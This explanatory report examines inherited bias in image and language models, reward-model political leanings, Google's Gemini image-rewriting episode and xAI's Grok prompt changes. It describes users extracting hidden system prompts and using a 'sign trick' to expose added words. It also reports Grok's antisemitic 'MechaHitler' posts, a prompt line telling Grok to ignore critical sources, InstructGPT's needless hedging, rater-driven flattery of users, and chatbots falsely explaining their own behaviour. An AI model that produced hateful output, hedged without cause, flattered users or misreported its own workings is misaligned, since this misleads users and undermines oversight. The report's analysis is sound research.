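# How Google and xAI tried to correct inherited bias in Gemini and Grok

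## What is inherited skew, and what happened with Gemini and Grok?

Gemini is Google's AI chatbot. Grok is the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also answers questions in public on Musk's social network X. Each company tried to offset a bias that its models had picked up in training, and each ended up apologizing for the results.

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini a feature that could create pictures of people. Users soon showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War (Baum and Villasenor, 2024, *Rendering misrepresentation*), and Google paused all images of people before the end of the month. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024) explained the error for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to return "a range of people", not a single ethnicity, when users requested football players or someone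 walking a dog, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Musk had been complaining that Grok was too close to the mainstream press, and had accused it of "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI responded the weekend before the posts by instructing Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI later apologised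 and blamed a different set of instructions, which had been live for 16 hours.

### How a model comes to lean

An inherited skew is a leaning in a model's output that comes from its training data or its raters and that no one set as a goal. A correction is a change the developer makes to offset an inherited skew. Both definitions depend on intent. If a company instructs its chatbot to recommend the company's own products, the resulting skew is not inherited, because the company chose it.

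Image generators tend to produce attractive faces, though nobody seems to have chosen this. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, collected faces from 27 image generators using prompts that never mentioned appearance. Twenty-three of the generators had enough rated images to compare, and human raters judged the faces from all 23 more attractive than photographs of real people. The bias probably comes from the pictures in the training data and from later tuning towards images that users like. Either could make faces more attractive without anyone intending it.

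Image generators produce a typical "doctor" in a similar way. The word doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, but a picture has to show them, so the generator uses features that went with the word in its training pictures. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared AI pictures of doctors in 30 specialties with workforce figures from the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the pictures but only 47% of the workforce. Neither of the two generators produced any pictures of women as general practitioners.

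Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested several open models on political statements from European voting-advice sites, such as the proposal that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. They put the statements to each model many times and in many wordings. The models tended to favour a larger welfare state, and so did the documents in their training data. This correlation does not prove that the documents caused the answers, but it is what one would expect if models reproduce the balance of opinion in that data.

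Most of that reading happens in pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns patterns from very large collections of text or images. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, while the training process adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model. No one specifies what it should say about childcare, but it predicts better if it has learned which arguments usually follow which questions. If one side of an argument appears more often in the text, the model becomes more likely to produce that side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined.

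A pretrained model is not yet very useful as an assistant. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Post-training uses example answers and ratings to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of an early version of the method, which OpenAI used to train a model called InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and adjusted the assistant until its answers earned high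 scores. The reward model, trained on a limited number of human judgments, can score far more answers than people have time to judge.

The rater pool is the group of people whose judgments go into this process. For InstructGPT, it was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the developers paid for only one judgment on most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of this group, and to their own because they wrote the rating instructions, not to human values in general.

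Ouyang and colleagues also found an unintended skew toward hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, the raters rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to treat hedging as a mark of quality. Political leanings can enter the same way, because rating guides contain many judgment calls about which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and Timoneda traces the habit of flattering users' beliefs to this preference.

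Reward models also inherit skew from the pretrained language models that developers usually build them on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to substantially reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama, and that was not enough for a third base model, Qwen.

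A little mathematics shows why ratings that take no side leave a skew where it was. Training against a reward model approximates this rule:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the probability that the model gave answer y to question x before this step, and π_r is the probability afterwards. r is the reward model's score, β sets how much that score counts, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model supports free childcare in 80% of its answers and opposes it in 20%. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the last factor is the same for both, and the finished model still splits 80 to 20. An even split would require the last factor to be four times as large for the opposing answer. The base model therefore affects the result directly, and as Christian and colleagues found, it also affects r.

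### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can try to offset a skew by changing the model itself, through its training data or post-training, or by changing only the model's input. One way to change the input is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer placed before the user's message. Another is prompt rewriting, which changes a user's request before it reaches the image model, usually without the user seeing the change.

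| Place | Speed and cost | Visibility to outsiders | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weeks to months; the most expensive | Very low unless the developer publishes the data | Blunt: affects many behaviours at once |
| Post-training | Days to weeks; usually a small share of the computing | Low: some developers publish their rules, few their ratings | Can target a type of question, but the effect spreads |
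| System prompt | Hours or less; almost free | High if published, otherwise low | Easy to word, hard to predict |
| Prompt rewriting | Hours or less; almost free | Low: the user normally sees only the picture | Can treat each request separately, if it recognises the request |

A developer generally has to repeat much of the training to change what a model learned in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with openly published training data, puts pretraining at about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips. The effect of changing the data is also hard to predict. Ceron and colleagues compared datasets that teams had gathered and filtered in different ways, and found that they leaned in the same direction on all eight policy issues studied. Filtering changed the strength of some stances but little else. A filter built to balance political opinion might do more, but the comparison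 did not include one.

Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining. For Olmo 3 it took about nine days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training used 4,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours, or under 2%, for a model that cost about €500,000 to train. InstructGPT's final training run was similarly small compared with the pretraining of its base model. These figures leave out raters' wages, and post-training's share can grow, as when the Olmo team later continued one post-training run for another 21 days.

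Post-training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the examples used. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French from training data that was almost entirely English. A correction that uses a few thousand examples can therefore improve or worsen answers to questions nobody thought to include. General post-training also does not automatically remove stereotypes. On two standard tests of bias, InstructGPT did no better than the model it came from.

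A developer can change a model's behavior the same day by editing its system prompt. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users saw the line in the prompt, which xAI left open to view, and the company removed it at once (Fortune, 2025). In July, critics noticed that the new Grok 4 often consulted Musk's opinions on sensitive subjects. xAI changed the prompt within days but was still working on "a fix to the underlying model," according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

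Most companies keep their system prompts private and tell their models to conceal them, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, but outsiders can check a prompt only if the published copy is the one in use. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts appears nowhere in the published history.

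A system prompt is easy to write, but its effect is hard to predict. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that it takes precedence over the user's message, and it applies in every conversation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who warned that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. Yet some leanings can't be corrected through the prompt. After the July posts, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). His remedy was a new foundation model, the slowest and most expensive option.

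Prompt rewriting began as a way to help with short requests. When Baum and Villasenor asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 for a banana, a language model first expanded the request into several lines about a ripe banana on a white background. The same step can include a diversity intervention, which is an instruction or added words meant to vary the race or gender of generated people. For example, "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people".

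In principle this is the most precise of the four, because the rewriter sees each request and could treat a street scene in Tokyo differently from an unspecified group of pedestrians. But in Baum and Villasenor's tests, small differences in wording determined whether it added diversity. Prompts for "rich people", without the words "a group of", led to no mention of diversity and mostly uniform pictures. Even with those words, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed any mix of skin tones. The image model's own bias also remained. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" 20 times, the rewritten prompts never mentioned race, sex or age, but the generator drew someone who appeared to be a young white man every time.

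Someone who sees only the final answer or picture usually cannot tell which of these places a leaning came from, because one that a company added on purpose can look exactly like an inherited one.

### Complaints in both directions

A developer whose model has inherited a skew can expect complaints whether it leaves the skew in place or tries to correct it. In 2023, Bloomberg journalists complained of bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted company heads as white men and rarely showed women as doctors or judges. Musk complained of bias in chatbots that he considered left-leaning. Developers who correct a skew face the charge of developer imposition, which is that a company puts its own values into a product against or without its users' wishes. Google faced this charge over Gemini's pictures, and xAI faced it over Grok's new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported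 on the morning of 8 July that those instructions had led users to accuse xAI of a renewed tilt to the right.

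## How strong are the skews that models inherit?

Auditors of image generators usually start with occupations, because they can compare the pictures with official statistics on who does each job. In 2023 three teams made this comparison for the US, and all three found the pictures more skewed than the workforce.

### Workers in the pictures of 2023

*Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (Bloomberg, 2023) examined more than 5,000 images from Stable Diffusion. Only 3% of the judges in the images looked like women, while 34% of US judges are women, according to the copy of the analysis in the AI Incident Database. Stable Diffusion gave fast-food workers darker skin 70% of the time, although 70% of fast-food workers in the US are white.

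For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They classified the faces with CLIP, the component of Stable Diffusion that links pictures to words. They averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of photographs of people in each self-reported race and gender group, then assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of the real workforce. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of the profession in the figures the team used. Cooks are more often white than chefs in the US, but the generator made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. CLIP also learned from web data, so its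 classifications may share some of the generator's bias.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues measured skews without labelling faces. They first generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and used software to sort them into 24 groups of similar-looking pictures. Then they generated portraits for 146 occupations and checked which group each portrait most resembled. The table shows how often portraits fell into groups associated with the word "woman", with the occupations split into fifths by women's share of the actual workforce.

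| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to matching the workforce's sex ratio in occupations dominated by one sex, but overrepresented men in mixed occupations. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 underrepresented women in both kinds of occupation. It also did worse than Stable Diffusion on race. In the occupations with the most Black workers, where 22% of the workforce is Black, 4.5% of DALL·E 2's portraits fell into groups associated with "Black", compared with about 16% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

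Bianchi and colleagues had a better impression of DALL·E. When they asked it for images of workers, it returned people of both sexes with a range of skin tones, which they attributed to OpenAI's measures against stereotyping. But they showed selected examples from the first page of results, whereas Luccioni and colleagues counted results. Neither team could see what OpenAI did to a prompt before the model received it. The measures seem to have covered mainly the biases OpenAI had thought of. A request for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else, while "a blonde woman leading a meeting" produced what the prompt described.

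The workforce is only a rough standard, since a generator learns from pictures and not from labour statistics. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) also examined the training data, and found that some biases were milder there than in the output of the generator Stable Diffusion XL. One possible reason is that generators favour the typical case. If 60% of the training pictures of managers show men, such a generator will draw a man much more than 60% of the time. Part of an inherited skew may therefore come from the learning process rather than the data.

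### What newer generators draw

Newer models are not consistently less skewed than older ones. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave the same prompts for 20 occupations to four successive versions of Stable Diffusion and used software to classify the 8,000 results. Men made up 77% of the pictures from version 1.5, 81% from the later SDXL and 70% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although women have historically dominated half of the occupations. The share of women among social workers rose from 22% in version 2.1 to 55% in 3 Medium, closer to the 82% in the US workforce. Pilots became more skewed, from between 80% and 88% men in the earlier versions to 98% in 3 Medium. The share of people whom the software classified as white rose from 57% to 62% over the four versions.

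The strength of the skew varies between commercial image generators. *BAFIS* (2026) found that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 showed equal numbers of men and women in pictures of workers, while Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium strongly favoured men when prompted in German. It did not find that the models exaggerated the imbalances in German labour statistics, so the amplification that the American audits reported may not hold for every model or country.

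An even split across occupations doesn't carry over to other requests. DALL·E 3 drew a young white man every time Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) left out occupation and status. In January 2026, the study asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's model drew women 94% of the time and OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. The results from OpenAI's model varied widely with the wording. "A human being" was a man in 99% of its pictures, and "someone" was a woman in 73%.

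Google's and OpenAI's image generators produced similar results on race. Software classified about 96% of the people in their pictures as white, though that figure may be somewhat too high. It found no Black people in Google's 1,600 pictures, roughly two years after Google had paused its earlier generator for adding diversity where it didn't belong. Measured skin colour was darker and more varied in Google's pictures than in OpenAI's, a difference that barely showed in the race labels, but makeup and lighting could account for some of it.

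A generator can also draw every group a user names but depict some more favorably than others. Alvero and colleagues asked 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and xAI's Grok Image, for faces from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories. They scored the results with software trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both of their main measures, faces requested as white scored higher than those requested as Black or Nigerian in every generator. Because the scoring software could itself be biased, the team also ran it on photographs of real people. On the two measures, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, and 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. Bias in the software could explain the gap in the photographs, but not why the gap was larger in the generated pictures.

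So the gender skew in images now depends heavily on the generator and the wording of the request, and it can reverse. The white default and the racial ordering have been more persistent.

### Political leanings in text

Researchers can't compare a model's political answers with workforce statistics. They usually give the model political statements and count how often it agrees with each side. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used 89 statements, some from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the rest from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The researchers wrote three versions of each statement, one with its politics reversed, and asked about each version in ten ways. They ran the full set three times on each of 11 models, which produced 88,110 answers.

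For statements from one side *d*, left or right, they counted the answers that agreed (A), disagreed (D) or stayed neutral (N), and calculated:

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad \text{Total} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model might agree with 70% of left-wing statements and disagree with 20%, while agreeing with 30% of right-wing statements and disagreeing with 60%. Its bias would be 0.5 on the left-wing statements and −0.3 on the right-wing ones, and its total would be −0.4. A model that agrees with every statement scores zero because it favors neither side.

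The study included three families of open models, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, before and after post-training. The pretrained versions scored around zero, and the post-trained versions scored further left in all three families. No model was clearly on the right, and none was extreme. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, but GPT-4 scored close to the centre.

Scores near zero don't establish that pretraining leaves a model balanced and post-training tilts it, because muddled answers can also produce such scores. Pretrained models often give muddled answers because they continue a text instead of replying to it. One pretrained Llama model looked moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its opinion and far to the right when they asked it to "please respond". The researchers had to discard about a third of all answers because their classifier could not place them with confidence. Except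 for GPT-3.5, the post-trained models' positions shifted less when the wording changed.

Questionnaire scores call for some caution, and their direction is more reliable than their exact size. On the quiz, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but on the academic survey it agreed that government should do more to provide for everyone.

Newer models have skewed in a consistent direction. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave the Political Compass statements to eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and allowed them only to agree or disagree. All eight scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 had the same economic score, −0.917, on a scale like the one above. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved about 0.24 to the right on economics when it answered in French.

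### Reward models that lean left

Post-training relies on reward models, so a political lean in them could pass into the finished assistant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested for such a lean using 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in similar style. A reward model with no political lean should score the two sides about equally on average. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human ratings all scored the left-leaning statements higher. The larger models leaned more, though they also differed in their training data.

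Ordinary ratings reflect several qualities of an answer, such as usefulness, harmlessness and truth. To isolate truth, the team trained new reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They started with three sizes of Pythia, a pretrained model that had not been trained on human ratings, and trained each size separately on each of four datasets. These covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other AI models. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 preferred the left-leaning statements.

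The researchers had not expected this, and looked for a flaw in the data. Political content was rare, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and they had removed what they found before training. They also checked whether wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. They tested this with a very simple model that used only short runs of words. It showed the same lean on the machine-written facts, so wording probably explains that case, but on the other three datasets its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

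This doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. Fulay and colleagues warn that their datasets represent truth imperfectly and that the reward models may have learned quirks of the data instead. Their political statements came from a language model and reflect American ideas of left and right. The left-wing lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning side higher. Scientific facts alone can't determine how high taxes should be, so the link between truth training and views on taxes must come from somewhere else. Pretraining is a good candidate. Pythia was pretrained on a great deal of text in which certain facts and certain political views appear together, so training it to favour the facts may have led it to favour the views too. If so, a reward model can come to lean left even when no rater prefers left-wing answers.

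### Separating the base model from the ratings

A reward model's bias could come from the people who supplied the ratings or from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They measured two broad kinds of value that psychologists distinguish, rather than left or right political leaning. Agency covers individual goals such as success and freedom, and communion covers relationships such as love and family.

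The researchers began with ten public reward models built on either Gemma or Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. Scoring the whole vocabulary meant they didn't have to guess which answers might score highly. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing ever", as it should if the scores reflect values and not a general tendency to score certain words highly. Of the Gemma group's ten top-scoring answers, five on average were communion words and none were agency words.

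These public models differed in their ratings as well as their base models, so comparing them couldn't establish the cause. The team therefore measured the probability that Gemma and Llama themselves assigned to the same words as answers. The same split appeared in both the post-trained versions and the versions that had only been through pretraining, which happens before raters judge anything.

They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Run backwards, the rule for training against a reward model gives the reward that would have turned model 1 into model 2:

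$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y to question x, β is the weight on the reward, as before, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a question. Used raw, this formula gives absurd weight to words that neither model would ever say. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in logarithms by the word's average probability in the two models, where p is its probability in the first and q in the second:

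$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A word that rises from 20% to 40% scores about 0.21, while one that grows a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, scores almost zero. With a small Gemma as model 1 and a small Llama as model 2, the top-scoring word for the greatest thing ever was "Freedom", and "Love" came second from last among more than 85,000 entries. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

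In the last step, the controlled training, only the base model differed, so any remaining gap had to come from it. The team repeated the training with two collections of ratings and with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. Which collection they used made little difference, but more comparisons narrowed the gap, as the Gemma version came to score "choice" higher and the Llama version "families" and "marriages". Another group's reward models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's method deliberately protected some of what the base model had learned.

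The design is good at separating the effect of the starting model from the effect of the ratings that come after it. Separating the effect of internet text from that of the developer's training is harder, because the controlled runs started from versions of Gemma and Llama that Google and Meta had already post-trained. Only the check on the pretrained versions separates those two effects. The controlled runs also used small models, the answers were single words, and a preference for love over freedom doesn't show where a model stands on a policy issue such as taxes.

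### Internet text or post-training?

Models may inherit their political skew from internet text, with developers merely passing it on, or they may acquire it largely in post-training, which developers run themselves.

Several findings support the first reading. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training datasets they examined. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models without human preference ratings, and the models still leaned left. Christian and colleagues found value differences in models before any post-training. Löhr and colleagues found the same lean in American and Chinese models, which have different developers but probably share much of their pretraining text. However, companies also borrow one another's post-training methods and data, which could have spread the lean too.

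The before-and-after comparison supports the second reading. All three model families that Faulborn and colleagues tested moved left in post-training. Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that pretrained models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after later training. That is hard to explain if post-training only makes an existing left-wing lean easier to see. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also supports this reading. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about either model to be sure, but it seems unlikely that the internet moved to the centre between the two.

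A political version of the experiment by Christian and colleagues would settle whether a model's lean comes from its pretraining or from the ratings used to train it afterward. Researchers would train different pretrained models on the same ratings, then train copies of one pretrained model on different ratings, and measure how far left or right each model leans. Neither Christian and colleagues nor Fulay and colleagues did this.

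The most plausible explanation so far is that pretraining supplies the associations and post-training turns them into a steady position. A pretrained model can continue a union leaflet or a speech to a chamber of commerce equally well. Post-training trains it to write in one voice, usually one that is careful, considerate and respectful of scientific authority. In the text the model has read, people who write like that may lean left more often than not. This would explain why pretrained models' political leanings change with the wording of the prompt, why assistants' leanings mostly don't, and why training on plain facts also shifts a model's politics. Researchers have measured the shift during post-training, but this explanation of it is still a guess.

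A company can less easily call a skew "unchosen" when it comes from post-training than when it comes from the web. In post-training, the company hires the raters, writes their instructions, picks the datasets and decides when the model is ready. A skew that enters at this stage still counts as inherited if nobody set it as a goal, but the company's own decisions produced it, and the company could have measured it before release.

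The image generator DALL·E 2 is a clear example of such a side effect. Luccioni and colleagues recount that when OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, the filter unintentionally made the model's bias worse, and the company had to add a further correction. Similarly, a company that builds on somebody else's model may pick Gemma or Llama for performance or price, but it also gets the model's values.

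## Why did Gemini produce historically false images, and could it have been avoided?

Before Google did the same with Gemini, OpenAI corrected its image generator DALL·E 2 by adding words to users' requests. It did this in the summer of 2022, and one user worked out the method the same day. By the time Google launched its own feature, OpenAI had published a description of several ways that rewriting a request can go wrong.

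### OpenAI's hidden words

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level".

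*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) takes its title from an unfinished prompt that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed into OpenAI's image generator. He got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was attaching words to the end of some prompts, a cruder method than retraining the model or improving how it chose pictures. The extra word would ordinarily describe the person, but here it completed the sentence, so the model painted it on the sign.

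New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported a similar result from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, whose prompt produced a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. The model would still show white people by default whenever the system added nothing to the prompt. But the method took little work and did change the pictures, and OpenAI kept it for the next version.

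DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, made prompt rewriting a normal part of the product. Users typed their requests to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts for the image model. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked for a posh pelican at the Monaco Grand Prix and got four pictures, each from a different prompt, including one for a photo and one for a watercolour. He could read each prompt by clicking on its picture, so the rewriting was less hidden than in DALL·E 2.

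OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that people in pictures from an early trial had been mostly white, young and female. It had therefore tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when it rewrote prompts. It warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human features to things that weren't human. It also conceded that its default mix of people might not match the population of any real culture or region.

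The instructions that Willison recovered from ChatGPT told it to state a descent and gender for every person in a picture. They also set limits, none of which mentioned history: ChatGPT was to leave memes and the origins of fictional characters alone, keep the intent of the original request, and make choices "grounded in reality".

The rule had changed by December, when Leben got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. Conitzer and Leben recount that ChatGPT now had to use all possible descents with equal probability. The six examples counted white people twice, as "Caucasian" and "White", and left out East Asians. The instructions still included the phrase "grounded in reality", followed by the example that people in one occupation should not all share a gender or race. That is sensible advice for a picture of doctors today but not for one of the signers of the Declaration of Independence. A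 month later Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the rule, though Baum and Villasenor still saw DALL·E 3 adding "diverse" to some prompts for groups that spring.

OpenAI had used two different targets in about 18 months, and Conitzer and Leben show how much such targets can differ. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population and 6% of its doctors. In 100 pictures of doctors, equal shares for five racial groups would mean 20 Black doctors, matching the population would mean 14, and matching the profession would mean 6. With no correction, there might be fewer than 6. People can reasonably disagree about which target is right for doctors. For a historical event, the only correct standard is the people who took part, and a rule based on any other population will produce false pictures.

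### Three weeks in February

Google had a bias to correct. Early prototypes of Gemini's image generator produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's summary of a Wired article. The finished feature launched at the start of February 2024.

About a week later, Peter Gostev, an AI expert, posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal its instructions for generating images. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Gostev noticed Google was explicitly adding ethnicities to users' requests, and suggested that this overcompensated for bias in the training data. He had found the likely cause about two weeks before Google paused the feature.

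The feature became notorious through posts on X. One showed Gemini's response to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father of America. According to The Washington Post, Gemini drew four men in colonial dress, none of them white and one wearing a Native American headdress. On Wednesday 21 February, Google acknowledged that Gemini was "missing the mark". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would continue to reflect its global user base for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that "historical contexts have more nuance to them". The next day, Google paused the generation of all pictures of people and promised an improved version "soon", Fortune (2024) reported. Raghavan's explanation followed on Friday.

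### From the chat window to the picture

Among other things, users asked Gemini for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced the result and inferred how Gemini had generated it.

Gemini's chatbot was a language model and couldn't draw, so when a user asked for a picture, the system wrote a prompt for a separate image model, Imagen 2. Ars Technica believed that Google's system inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into this prompt. Imagen 2 then received a prompt for something like a South Asian German soldier in 1943, and drew that. The user saw the pictures next to the original request, with no sign that the prompt had been changed.

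Google's Raghavan confirmed that the feature used Imagen 2 and wrote that Google had "tuned" it to show a range of people, but he didn't mention prompt rewriting. "Tuned" usually refers to extra training, but developers also use it loosely. OpenAI, for example, used it to describe editing ChatGPT's standing instructions. Raghavan could therefore have meant that Google added words to users' prompts, but his wording doesn't establish that it did.

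Mike Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account of what happened between a user's request and the finished picture, though it is very hostile to Google and relies on unnamed employees. According to Solana, the chatbot passed the request to a smaller language model whose only job was to rewrite prompts. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become several prompts, such as one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and another for a Black woman holding a wrench. The smaller model had learned to do this from examples written by a third language model, which followed several pages of diversity instructions from Google. The system checked both the prompts and the finished pictures against its safety policy before the user saw anything.

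If Solana's sources were right, Google's engineers would have had to retrain the rewriter to fix the feature, not just delete a sentence. They would have needed new examples, including historical requests that the rewriter should leave alone.

### How good is the evidence for added words?

Some of the evidence comes from Gemini's own account. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, quoted a conversation in which Gemini said it had added words like "diverse" and "inclusive", or specific ethnicities and genders, to a request for a leprechaun. Ars Technica mentioned a similar account on X. Both reports may come from the same conversation, and chatbots often produce false explanations of their own behaviour. Instructions that a chatbot copies out are better evidence. Willison argues that models are very good at repeating text they have just been given, and said he had yet to see a leaked prompt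 that turned out to be false. Gostev's finding was closer to a copied instruction than to an explanation.

Users also reported that the sign trick worked on Gemini, with the added words appearing on signs in its pictures. This is stronger evidence that words were added to prompts, because an image model is unlikely to write "black african" on an English king's sign unless those words were in its prompt.

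Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, perhaps at random. Or it might have been generating more pictures than it displayed, say ten for every four shown, and moving those of people with darker skin to the front. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

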